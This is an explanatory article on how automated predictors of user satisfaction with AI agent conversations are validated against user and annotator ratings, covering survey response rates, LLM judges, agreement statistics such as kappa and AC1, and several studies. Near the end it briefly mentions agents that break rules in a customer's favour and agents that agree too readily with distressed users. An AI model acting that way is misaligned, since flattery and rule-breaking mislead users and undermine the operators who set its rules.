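# How automated satisfaction predictors for AI agent conversations are validated against human ratings

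## What satisfaction predictors do and what they are checked against

Companies that deploy AI agents want to know whether users are satisfied with their conversations. A satisfaction predictor is a program that reads a conversation with an AI agent and estimates how satisfied the user was. Most recent predictors use a large language model, the same kind of system that powers the agents. To find out how far to trust the estimates, researchers compare them with human ratings. This is difficult because people rate the same conversation differently.

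In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's AI agent about the refund for headphones she returned two weeks ago. The agent finds the order, apologises, confirms the refund and tells her the money will reach her card within ten working days. She types "ok, thanks", then rates the conversation 2 out of 5 in a survey. Later, three people who had no part in the conversation read the transcript and rate how satisfied she seems as 4, 5 and 3. A predictor reads the same transcript and outputs 4, which matches the average of the three readers' ratings but is two points higher than the customer's own.

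The user rating is her own score of 2, which the predictor missed by two points. The other three scores are annotator ratings, and the predictor exactly matched their average, the panel mean of 4. The annotators differ from each other by 1, 1 and 2 points across the three possible pairs, or 1.33 on average, which is a crude measure of human-human agreement. The predictor differs from them by 0, 1 and 1 points, or 0.67 on average. If the shop uses the annotators' 1.33 as its human benchmark, the level of agreement a predictor has to reach, the predictor passes easily despite being well off about the one person whose satisfaction was at issue. She may have already written twice that week, which the transcript does not show. The five scores also don't measure whether the money arrived.

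### Why companies predict satisfaction instead of asking

Customer-service departments usually send a short survey, known as CSAT (for "customer satisfaction"), after a conversation, but most people do not answer it. Fin, a company that sells both a customer-service agent and a satisfaction predictor, reports in *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* that its clients sent the survey after 39% of conversations and 21% of recipients replied, so only 8% of all conversations received a score.

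Users rarely press feedback buttons. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) gave possible reasons. One found it hard to explain what was wrong with a response, and another gave up on feedback once the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice". If many users give up this way, some of the most frustrated ones leave no feedback.

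The people who respond to surveys may not be typical. In an extreme case, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports that 415 of 470 physicians left no feedback on AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes, while one left 151 comments. The direction of the bias in customer service is less clear. Cisco's *Overview of Auto CSAT*, the guide to a commercial predictor for call centres, says that replies come mostly from customers with either good or bad experiences. Fin instead found that, among conversations handled by human staff, those with a survey reply had predicted scores 13% higher than those without, which suggests that happy customers reply more. It found no such pattern for conversations handled by its AI agent. However, Fin measured the survey's bias with its own predictor, so these results depend on the predictor's accuracy.

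Other records of behaviour are plentiful but ambiguous. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BoRP* that a long session may mean the user was absorbed or lost. The alternative is to read the transcripts, but there are too many for people to read them all. At three minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take one person 5,000 hours. Sun and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, put the computing cost of scoring that many with their cheapest predictor at about $4.

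### Three ways to build a predictor

The oldest approach works from measurements of the conversation. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, set out a method for the spoken dialogue systems of the day, such as telephone lines for train times. The inputs are a measure of task success and various costs, such as the number of turns or the number of "repair" utterances that go into clearing up misunderstandings. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce users' survey scores. In the paper's worked example, which uses made-up data for sixteen users, the result is:

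performance = 0.40 × N(task success) − 0.78 × N(repair utterances)

Here N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, so the two weights are comparable. The toy example compares two train-timetable agents. Agent A has higher task success than agent B (0.83 against 0.66) but also has more repair utterances per conversation (27 against about 10). A still scores lower on satisfaction, at −0.44 against +0.44 for B, though with so few users the difference is only a trend.

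Walker and colleagues noted that nobody needs to collect more ratings once the weights are known, but they warned against applying the weights to another agent or task. In keeping with that warning, Cisco's similar but more recent predictor learns from each client's own surveys, call transcripts and operational data. It needs at least 250 interactions with survey replies before it can start, so clients that run no surveys cannot use it. It retrains every 30 days.

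An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a large language model that is given the transcript and a scoring guide and returns a score, often with a reason. The guide for one such judge in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) reserves 1 for a reply that clearly fails the user's need and 5 for one that is specific, complete and ready to use. A 3 falls just on the dissatisfied side, and a 4 means that the reply basically meets the need, with minor flaws. The refund conversation could get a 4 under a guide like this because the agent's answer was clear and the customer could act on it, and the guide has no entry for a customer who is frustrated by waiting.

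Where does the guide come from? Usually somebody writes it. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 derive it from users' feedback instead, by a method they call SPUR:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each.
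2. It condenses these lists, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction (gratitude, say, or a follow-up question) and ten of dissatisfaction (repetition, or pointing out an error).
3. For a new conversation it decides whether each sign is present and, if so, scores its likely effect on the user from 1 to 10. The satisfaction points minus the dissatisfaction points give the result.

In the refund conversation, "ok, thanks" might earn 5 points for gratitude, with no points for dissatisfaction to offset them. On conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, SPUR reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, out of 100) of 75.4, against 68.3 for GPT-4 without the learned guide. As with earlier predictors, a guide learned from one system worked less well on others. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot guide with one learned from the system under test, F1 rose by 13% on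 average across three other sets of conversations. For a booking assistant, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were not in the Copilot guide. Thumbs ratings are also biased training data, because Copilot users gave more of their praise by button and more of their complaints in what they typed.

BoRP, a predictor developed by Sun and colleagues, scores conversations using a language model's internal activations instead of a written verdict. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes while reading text, and they can carry a judgement that doesn't appear in its written output. The model reads the conversation with two versions of a scoring prompt, one that points to a high score and one that points to a low score. BoRP then subtracts one set of activations from the other, which largely cancels out whatever the two readings share, such as the topic. A regression fitted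 to 700 sessions with expert ratings turns the remaining difference into a score between 1 and 5. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't use models that companies offer only through a text interface.

### How a validation study runs

Validation begins with a sample of conversations, and the proportion of good and bad ones can change which predictor looks better. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to tell good interactions from bad ones, using 1,000 of each. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 89.1% of the good and 61.5% of the bad, for an overall accuracy of 75.3%. DeepSeek V3 called nearly everything good, so it recognised 99.7% of the good but only 11.6% of the bad, for an overall accuracy of 55.6%. If nine in ten conversations had been good, the same rates would have given DeepSeek V3 an accuracy of 90.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 86.3%. DeepSeek V3 would then have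 looked like the better predictor, even though it misses most unhappy users.

People then rate the sample. Researchers have to choose who rates (the users themselves, crowd workers or experts), what question they answer, and how many people rate each conversation. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) used a competition dataset of 185 conversations, each rated by a single annotator. With only one rating per conversation, researchers can measure how well a predictor matches the annotators but not how well the annotators agree with each other.

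Next the predictor scores the same conversations, which it must not have been trained on, without seeing the human ratings. ServiceNow's *Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM*, the documentation for a commercial predictor, warns that if the customer's survey reply is still in the transcript, the model is likely to copy the score. Even a small change to an LLM judge makes it a different predictor. When Sun and colleagues asked one model to give its reason before its score, instead of the score alone, its agreement with experts fell from 0.57 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

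The last two steps are to measure how closely the predictor agrees with the human raters and to compare that with how closely the raters agree with each other. The measure may be a correlation or a chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches expected if raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do.

A small study in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared two LLM judges with human annotators. The researchers drew 175 pairs of conversations from across their experimental conditions and paid two annotators per pair to say which conversation the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. The annotators did not know which system had produced which conversation. The LLM judges answered the same question. On average, the judges matched a human answer 59.0% of the time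 (kappa 0.34), while the two humans matched each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19).

So the judges beat the human benchmark, but that benchmark was low, since the annotators had three answers to choose from and agreed less than half the time. BoRP's chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.80, much higher than that of the judges in the persona study, but still below its benchmark, the experts' agreement with one another, which was above 0.90.

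Vendors tend not to report how well human raters agree with each other. Fin had its most experienced support agents score 2,000 conversations, and its predictor reached an F-score of 0.8 against their ratings. Intercom's *CX Scores*, on the same product, sets 0.8 as the threshold for release. The F-score combines how often humans agree when the predictor flags a bad experience with how many of the bad experiences found by humans it catches. Neither source gives the F-score that one support agent would get against another, so 0.8 could be close to the human level or well below it.

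Cisco says its predictions fall within one point of the customer's actual score, which it describes as the variation to expect among human evaluators, but it gives no measurement of that variation. The one-point standard is also loose, especially for the three-point surveys that Cisco's predictor supports, where a program that always answers 2 would never be more than one point off.

### Reliability and validity

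Agreement among raters is related to reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between conversations rather than rater noise. If 40% of the variation in a shop's ratings comes from annotators' moods and habits, the reliability is 0.6. When ratings are reliable, another panel, or the same one a month later, would put the conversations in much the same order.

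Ratings are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, and even highly consistent ratings can fail to do so. The experts in the BoRP study all scored against one guide, which a language model had drafted and people had then refined. The shared guide helped them reach agreement above 0.90, which shows that they could apply it consistently, but not that their scores matched how users felt, since nobody in the study asked them. Researchers did ask users in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), where four LLM judges predicted users' satisfaction with a research tool no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

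Whether ratings are valid also depends on what they are used for. The three annotators may have been right that most customers would be content with the refund conversation, but their ratings would still be poor evidence that the shop paid the refund. *GAUGE* (2026) tested whether satisfaction was linked to task success in conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. Of the conversations that a human panel found satisfying, 57.3% had failed at the task, about the same as the failure rate overall. The figure stayed between 56.4% and 60.5% whichever annotator the researchers left out. They also made some conversations worse on purpose. Among these, the panel gave its highest rating, 4.6 out of 7, to one that broke off in the middle of the task.

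## The user's own rating and the outside annotator's rating

A user's rating and an annotator's rating measure different things, even when they use the same five-point scale. The user reports how she feels, which depends on what she wanted, what she expected and what happened before the conversation started. The annotator has to guess the user's feelings from the text. When the text gives no clue, the annotator probably rates how well the agent seems to have done instead. This could explain why the annotators in the refund example rated the conversation higher than the customer did.

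Testing a predictor against annotators' ratings shows how well it predicts users' satisfaction only if those ratings correlate with the users' own. Several studies have collected both ratings for the same conversations, and in most of them the correlation is weak.

### Annotators who agree with each other but not with the user

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of conversations with TWIZ-v2, an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and do-it-yourself tasks. TWIZ-v2 asked for an optional rating from 1 to 5 at the end of a conversation, and about 5,000 of the 30,000 conversations received one. Three annotators then read the transcripts of 100 rated conversations, 20 at each rating level, and rated them on the same scale from the user's perspective.

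The annotators agreed fairly well with each other but much less with the users. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two people rank the conversations in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.70 between annotators and 0.24 between annotators and users. When the researchers reduced the ratings to negative (1 or 2) or positive (3 to 5), the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time (kappa 0.59) and with the users 61% of the time (kappa 0.22).

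The 61% agreement is only one point higher than a program would get by always answering "positive". The sample had 20 conversations at each rating level, so 60 of the 100 users gave a positive rating. The annotators' kappa is still above zero because they identified some of the unhappy users, which such a program never does.

The annotators were probably stricter than the users, but this can't be the main reason for the gap between their ratings. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to strictness because the annotators' average score was 2.7, against 3.4 for users. However, the 3.4 matches the average of all 5,000 rated conversations. The sample had 20 conversations at each level of user rating, so its user average must be 3.0, and the difference on the same conversations was about 0.3 points. Strict annotators can also rank conversations exactly as users do. If they had taken half a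 point off every user's score, the Spearman correlation would have been 1. It was 0.24, so the annotators put the conversations in a different order, either because they cared about different things or because they lacked information that shaped the users' scores.

Users tended to give higher ratings when they got further with a task. Those who never started one gave an average of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. Across all the rated conversations, a simple measure of how far the user got correlated 0.26 with the rating. Three people who read whole transcripts matched users' ratings no better than this measure did, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

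An older study found much the same in conversations that had no task. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, used recordings of people chatting with experimental Alexa "socialbots". After each conversation, Alexa asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the socialbot again. Annotators listened to the conversations and estimated the users' satisfaction. Across 929 conversations, their estimates had a correlation of 0.22 with the users' ratings, and leaving out the middling user ratings raised this only to 0.27. These annotators could hear the user's tone of voice, so reading instead of listening probably doesn't fully explain the weak result for TWIZ-v2.

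Annotators may agree with each other because they share an overall impression of whether a conversation went well. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 crowd workers to rate 200 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The workers took the viewpoint of the person looking for a film and scored 18 qualities. Their scores for satisfaction, trust, willingness to use the service and willingness to buy were so closely correlated that they looked like one judgement. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of specific qualities.

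A single worker's satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30, while the average of about five workers' ratings had a reliability of 0.69. Adding annotators makes the panel mean more reliable, but possibly as a measure of the general impression rather than the user's own satisfaction. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people in the conversations, so they could not test how closely the panel's ratings matched them. In the refund example, using thirty annotators instead of three would give a very precise estimate of the average reader's score, but if that score is about 4, it is still two points away from the customer's.

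Annotators did better in Hong and colleagues' study of a Chinese AI assistant. Three experts, each with more than three years' experience in customer-service call centres, judged whether users had given responses good or bad feedback. Each expert judged 50 cases, half with good feedback and half with bad, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time. Language models had already screened the cases for credible and representative feedback, so the cases were probably easier than a random sample. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher, with 75.3% on the full set, but 50 cases per expert are too few to show that it was more accurate than the experts.

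### Experts and LLM judges

Expertise in the subject of the conversation seems to help outside annotators match the user's ratings, up to a point. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five AI health coaches about topics that mattered to them, such as sleep or fitness, and then answered 19 questions about each coach on a five-point scale. Three professional coaches and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated all 155 transcripts on the same questions, and the researchers averaged the three coaches' scores. The table gives the intraclass correlation for each pair of raters, which is 1 when their scores are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

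| Questions about | Experts and users | LLM judge and users | Experts and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of the chatbot | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Bond between coach and client | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Support for the client's motivation | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The experts' ratings were closer to the users' ratings than the LLM judge's were on everything except motivation, where both did badly. The judge did best on goal setting, which includes questions such as whether a goal is specific and has a deadline. Those are much easier to check in the text than whether the user felt a bond with the coach.

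Experts also apply professional standards that users may not share. Before their study, Srinivas and colleagues interviewed coaches, who named understanding a client's goals and motivation as a core skill. Yet users who said that an agent helped them explore their motivation tended to be less satisfied with it, when the analysis controlled for their other answers. The researchers suggest this is because the least popular agent also asked a lot about motivation. Even so, an expert who gave that agent credit for good practice would have agreed less with users about it.

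*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* tested LLM judges on a more personal task, and they did no better than always giving the most common answer. The users were 21 computer scientists who tried a research tool in 90-minute interviews. The tool inferred a profile of each person's interests from five papers, proposed ways to tailor a report, and wrote it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. From the rest, the researchers identified nine common complaints, such as a profile that overgeneralised from a few papers or a report that was too vague.

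They then tested whether four LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. For each complaint, they combined outputs that users had disliked with twice as many that users had liked. Half of the liked outputs closely resembled the disliked ones in style. Always predicting "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time on such a set. The judges had the same context as the users, a definition of the complaint and six worked examples, but none of them reliably did better than this baseline on any complaint.

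The lookalikes made this test hard, and the researchers acknowledge that another prompt or a specially trained model might do better. They compared the judges with a fixed rule, not with human readers, so a colleague who read the same profile might also have failed.

### Closer agreement in a study at Amazon

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), a study from Amazon, reported a much better result. Eight people worked through 30 set goals with Alexa, and for half of the goals they rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Three annotators listened to the same exchanges, totaling 950 turns, and scored each response under a new scheme called Response Quality. The average of their scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' ratings, and the annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.94 with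 each other. Among three inexperienced annotators who scored other conversations, the correlation was still 0.75.

For the remaining goals, the users rated how the interaction had gone so far, turn by turn. Three other annotators did the same under an older scheme, Interaction Quality. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the users' ratings and only 0.20 with each other's. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues' (2019) *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, an earlier account of the study, gives slightly higher figures for these correlations, 0.36 and 0.26.

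| Study | What the users did | What people rated | Annotators with each other | Annotators with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Recipes and DIY tasks they chose | Whole conversation | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Kim and colleagues | Open-ended chat | Whole conversation | 0.60 (for how satisfied single utterances sounded) | 0.22 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues, Response Quality | Set goals | One response | 0.94 | 0.76 |
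| Bodigutla and colleagues, Interaction Quality | Set goals | Interaction so far | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Agreement probably depends partly on whether people rate a single turn or a whole conversation. If someone asks Alexa to cancel an appointment and it says that it doesn't know how, there is little to interpret. Over a whole conversation, the annotator has to decide how much one failure matters among several successes, and the user may weigh them differently. The two Amazon results support this, since the users and the assistant were the same and the correlation still fell from 0.76 for turns to 0.32 for conversations. But the goals and the annotators also differed between the two halves of the study, and the researchers dropped turns where users were unsure of their running ratings.

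The instructions were also more specific. Under Response Quality, 1 means that Alexa failed to understand and fulfil the request, 2 that it understood but did not satisfy the request in any way, and 4 that it succeeded but said more than necessary or took extra turns. Annotators could also use what happened next as evidence, such as the user rephrasing the request or sounding frustrated. TWIZ-v2's annotators were told only to judge overall satisfaction as the user would.

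Assigned goals also make the user's satisfaction easier to predict. Someone who books a cinema ticket because a researcher asked her to doesn't much mind which film it is, so her satisfaction depends mostly on whether the booking works. People who used TWIZ-v2 at home had their own reasons for opening a recipe, and many of them were only browsing.

The number of users may matter more than any of this. Eight people supplied all 950 Response Quality turns, about 120 each, so most of the variation in their ratings would come from differences between responses, which annotators can hear. In TWIZ-v2, 92% of the users were unique, so nearly every rating came from a different person with a different idea of what deserves a 4, and annotators can't tell how generous a user is.

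So the 0.76 is good evidence that annotators can tell whether a voice assistant did what a person asked, and that people with assigned goals are satisfied when it does, but weak evidence that annotators can tell how customers with their own problems feel about a long conversation. Scores for single responses can help predict satisfaction with longer conversations, at least when the goals are assigned. Bodigutla and colleagues collected 1,042 ratings of whole conversations from ten users and trained a model to tell satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. Adding predicted scores for the individual turns raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 79%.

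### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript leaves out earlier events, such as any previous messages from the refund customer, and facts about the user herself. In the study of the research tool, one common complaint was that a profile drew a false contrast ("You are X, not Y", when the user was Y). Such a sentence can be fluent and plausible, and may even cite the user's papers, but only she knows it is wrong. Some participants also rejected a suggestion because they didn't trust the tool to carry it out, and an annotator couldn't tell this from the suggestion itself.

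*PersonaCUABench* (2026) deliberately recreates this gap. It tests agents that operate a computer for a simulated user, which is a language model that is given the full task. Two human annotators saw the dialogue, the agent's final answer, and the titles and addresses of the open web pages, but not the original task. On a five-point scale, each annotator gave the same score as the simulated user about 37% of the time. Their kappas with the simulated user, which gave partial credit for near misses, were 0.37 and 0.44. Some of the disagreement may come from how the language model tends to score, and not from the extra information it has.

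Users also leave many of their reactions unstated. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. They trained or prompted models to identify the messages users typed straight after those responses. They scored the models by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct as one moves down a list ranked from most to least likely. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of all messages that followed a dissatisfying response. The best method reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, reached 26% from the message alone.

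In one of these messages, a user who had asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop replied with just "SHORTER". The user had marked the first version as dissatisfying, but an annotator could easily read the reply as an ordinary editing request, since people often ask for a shorter version of something they like.

A user's opinion of the agent can also change after the chat ends. A customer who rated the agent 2 may think better of it if her refund arrives on day three, and worse if it hasn't arrived by day twelve. A survey sent when the chat closes misses these changes, so a predictor trained on such surveys learns how people feel at that moment. PersonaCUABench tries to separate the earlier and later opinions by collecting one rating when the agent delivers its work and, for tasks that change something on a website, another after the rater has seen what changed.

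User ratings are also noisy. The same customer might have given the same conversation a higher score on a better day. Because users normally rate a conversation only once, researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from annotators missing something real and how much comes from variation in the users' own scores.

### Adding a memory of the user

If the problem is that outside annotators don't know the user, one remedy is to give the predictor information about the user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (PersTurnBench) does this with the user's ratings from earlier conversations. The data come from 90 Chinese users who planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant and rated every response they received, 6,474 in total.

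To predict a user's ratings in one kind of task, a language model first reads the conversations she rated in the other kinds and writes a structured memory. The memory records her average score and how often she uses each point on the scale. The model also compares responses she rated 3 with those she rated 4 to work out what makes a response acceptable to her, and compares 4s with 5s to work out what makes one excellent. An LLM judge then uses the memory to decide whether she would find a new response acceptable and, if so, whether she would find it excellent.

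The last step adjusts the judge's scores to match the spread of the rater's past ratings. Suppose a quarter of her past ratings were 2s, half were 3s and a quarter were 4s, and the judge gives four new responses scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The method keeps the responses in the same order but changes their scores to 2, 3, 3 and 4.

The judge with both the memory and the adjustment reached an agreement of 0.36 with users, on a version of kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones. The best judge without personal information reached 0.20. For finding dissatisfied turns, the F1 score was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best judge without personal information, which used a learned guide in the style of SPUR. Rating single turns was not enough by itself to produce agreement like Amazon's, though these were LLM judges built on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rather than human annotators.

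Much of the improvement in kappa from 0.20 to 0.36 seems to come from knowing how a person uses the scale. A crude method that reused the user's score for a similar earlier turn reached 0.30. It was much worse at finding dissatisfied turns, with an F1 of 0.24, so comparing the new response with the memory also helps. In a test with 20 of the users, agreement was 0.07 without the memory, 0.28 with it and 0.34 after the adjustment. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, raised it to a still modest 0.42.

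Because the adjustment forces each batch of scores to match the user's past ratings, the average hardly moves if the agent suddenly gets worse. To compare AI models, the benchmark therefore uses another version of the adjustment, which maps scores through a fixed reference for each user and keeps the differences between models.

The memory needs past ratings from the same person, but most customers never answer a survey. Hong and colleagues instead asked language models to infer the user's likely knowledge, goal, mood and expectations from the conversation itself before judging the response. This improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average across five models, while asking them to reason step by step or showing them examples gave smaller and less consistent gains. However, an inferred profile can't include anything the user never revealed.

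### Which rating suits which purpose

A company that wants to know how its customers feel should validate its predictor against ratings from those customers, even if the ratings are few and noisy. Random noise in users' scores largely averages out over thousands of conversations, but a systematic difference between users and annotators does not. If annotators rate every conversation 0.3 points lower than users do, a predictor that matches the annotators will be 0.3 points too low no matter how much data the company collects. The company can correct for a constant gap like this if it has some user ratings for comparison, but correction is much harder when annotators undervalue the kinds of conversation that users like.

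User ratings are most needed for personal products, such as a tool that tailors its output to each user or a coach that is supposed to motivate people, because outside annotators are a poor substitute for the user. For an assistant that carries out short, explicit requests, trained annotators may be good enough, and they are easier to recruit.

Annotators are the better choice for judging the agent's conduct. Unlike a customer who gives a single score for the whole conversation, they can apply the company's standards consistently, for example on whether the agent explained the refund policy correctly, and can identify the response where things went wrong. It makes sense to call their rating a quality score rather than a satisfaction score, because customers may be quite happy with an agent that breaks the rules in their favour. Whether the agent completed the task is a separate question,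 best checked against records of what it did.

Users are sometimes in a bad position to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), people without special training rated AI replies to someone seeking emotional support. By majority vote, they spotted only 60% of the replies that two trained experts had both marked as endorsing what the person said. Such differences did not necessarily show up in how helpful or desirable people found the replies. A company worried that its agent agrees too readily with distressed users needs trained annotators to look for this, because satisfied users are unlikely to complain about it.

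## Measures of agreement and what each can hide

Once a company has decided whose ratings to use, it needs a number for how closely the predictor matches them. A predictor can do well on one such number and badly on another. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six LLM judges with human raters at Bloomberg, scoring the output of legal search tools from 1 to 4. Four of the judges did as follows:

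| Judge | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Prometheus2-8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o came first on every measure, but its agreement with people looks mediocre on one, at 0.35, and good on another, at 0.78. LLaMA2-70B matched the human scores less often than any other judge, yet only GPT-4o came closer to the human ranking of the items.

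### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, also called accuracy or exact match, is the share of conversations that the predictor and the human score the same. It is easy to understand, but it gives no credit for near misses and can be high by chance. If two raters each choose "satisfactory" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of conversations (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

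Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two people who read nothing get 0. Like percent agreement, kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5.

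Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch themselves admitted these cut-offs were arbitrary.

Percent agreement can be much higher than kappa, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers counted. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where people had compared two chatbot answers and picked the better one or called a tie. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance explains only part of this gap. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about 33%, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The study's percent agreement excluded comparisons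 that people had called ties, while its kappa apparently included them, so the ties probably account for most of the gap.

### When nearly every conversation is satisfactory

Suppose humans rate 90 of 100 conversations satisfactory and 10 unsatisfactory. Predictor A labels all 100 satisfactory. Predictor B identifies 5 of the 10 unsatisfactory conversations and wrongly flags 5 satisfactory ones. Both predictors agree with the humans on 90 conversations.

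| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Recall on satisfactory conversations | 100% | 94% |
| Recall on unsatisfactory conversations | 0% | 50% |

For A, chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. B predicts "satisfactory" 90 times, so its chance agreement is 0.82 and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

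Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but replaces p_e with another quantity:

AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

For two labels, π is the average of the two raters' shares of "satisfactory". Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain that Gwet assumes raters are certain about some cases and toss a coin for the rest. A more lopsided split between the labels therefore suggests fewer coin tosses, so AC1 subtracts least for chance when nearly all conversations get the same label, which is when kappa subtracts most. For A, π is 0.95 and γ is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. For B, γ is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. A scores slightly higher because it never uses the rarer label.

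Researchers turn to AC1 because kappa can seem too low when raters rarely disagree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on the scores of 13 of 14 AI models on one criterion, but their kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores had the same value. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators had a kappa of 0.000 on some subsets of the data because one of them always chose the more common answer, while AC1 stayed high. AC1 became popular partly through *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (2013), in which Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, tried both measures on diagnoses of personality disorder. AC1 may also be steadier in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which it often varied less than several versions of kappa.

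Vach and Gerke argue that AC1 can't replace kappa. If two raters each mark 10 of 100 conversations bad, with no overlap, they agree on 80, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Two people who read nothing and each marked 10 conversations bad at random would get an AC1 of about 0.78 on average. For the same reason, the Landis and Koch labels don't apply to AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* adds that "chance" in these formulas depends on a model of how raters would behave, so switching to AC1 changes what is measured rather than fixing kappa.

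Kappa is more useful than raw agreement for evaluating satisfaction predictors. A program that always predicts the most common rating may rarely be wrong, but it scores a kappa of 0 because it provides no information about which users are unhappy.

When few conversations are bad, a single one can noticeably change kappa. If B had found 6 of the 10 bad conversations instead of 5, its kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52. Kappa also depends on the share of bad conversations, so comparing kappas from samples with different shares of unhappy users is misleading. If only 2% of conversations were bad and B recognised good and bad ones at the same rates as before, its kappa would be 0.21.

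### Recall on dissatisfied conversations

Recall on dissatisfied conversations is the share of them that the predictor finds. It is 0% for A and 50% for B, which makes the difference between them obvious, and adding more satisfied customers to the sample doesn't change it. A validation study should also give the number of dissatisfied conversations. B's 50% is based on only ten dissatisfied conversations, so its true recall could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%.

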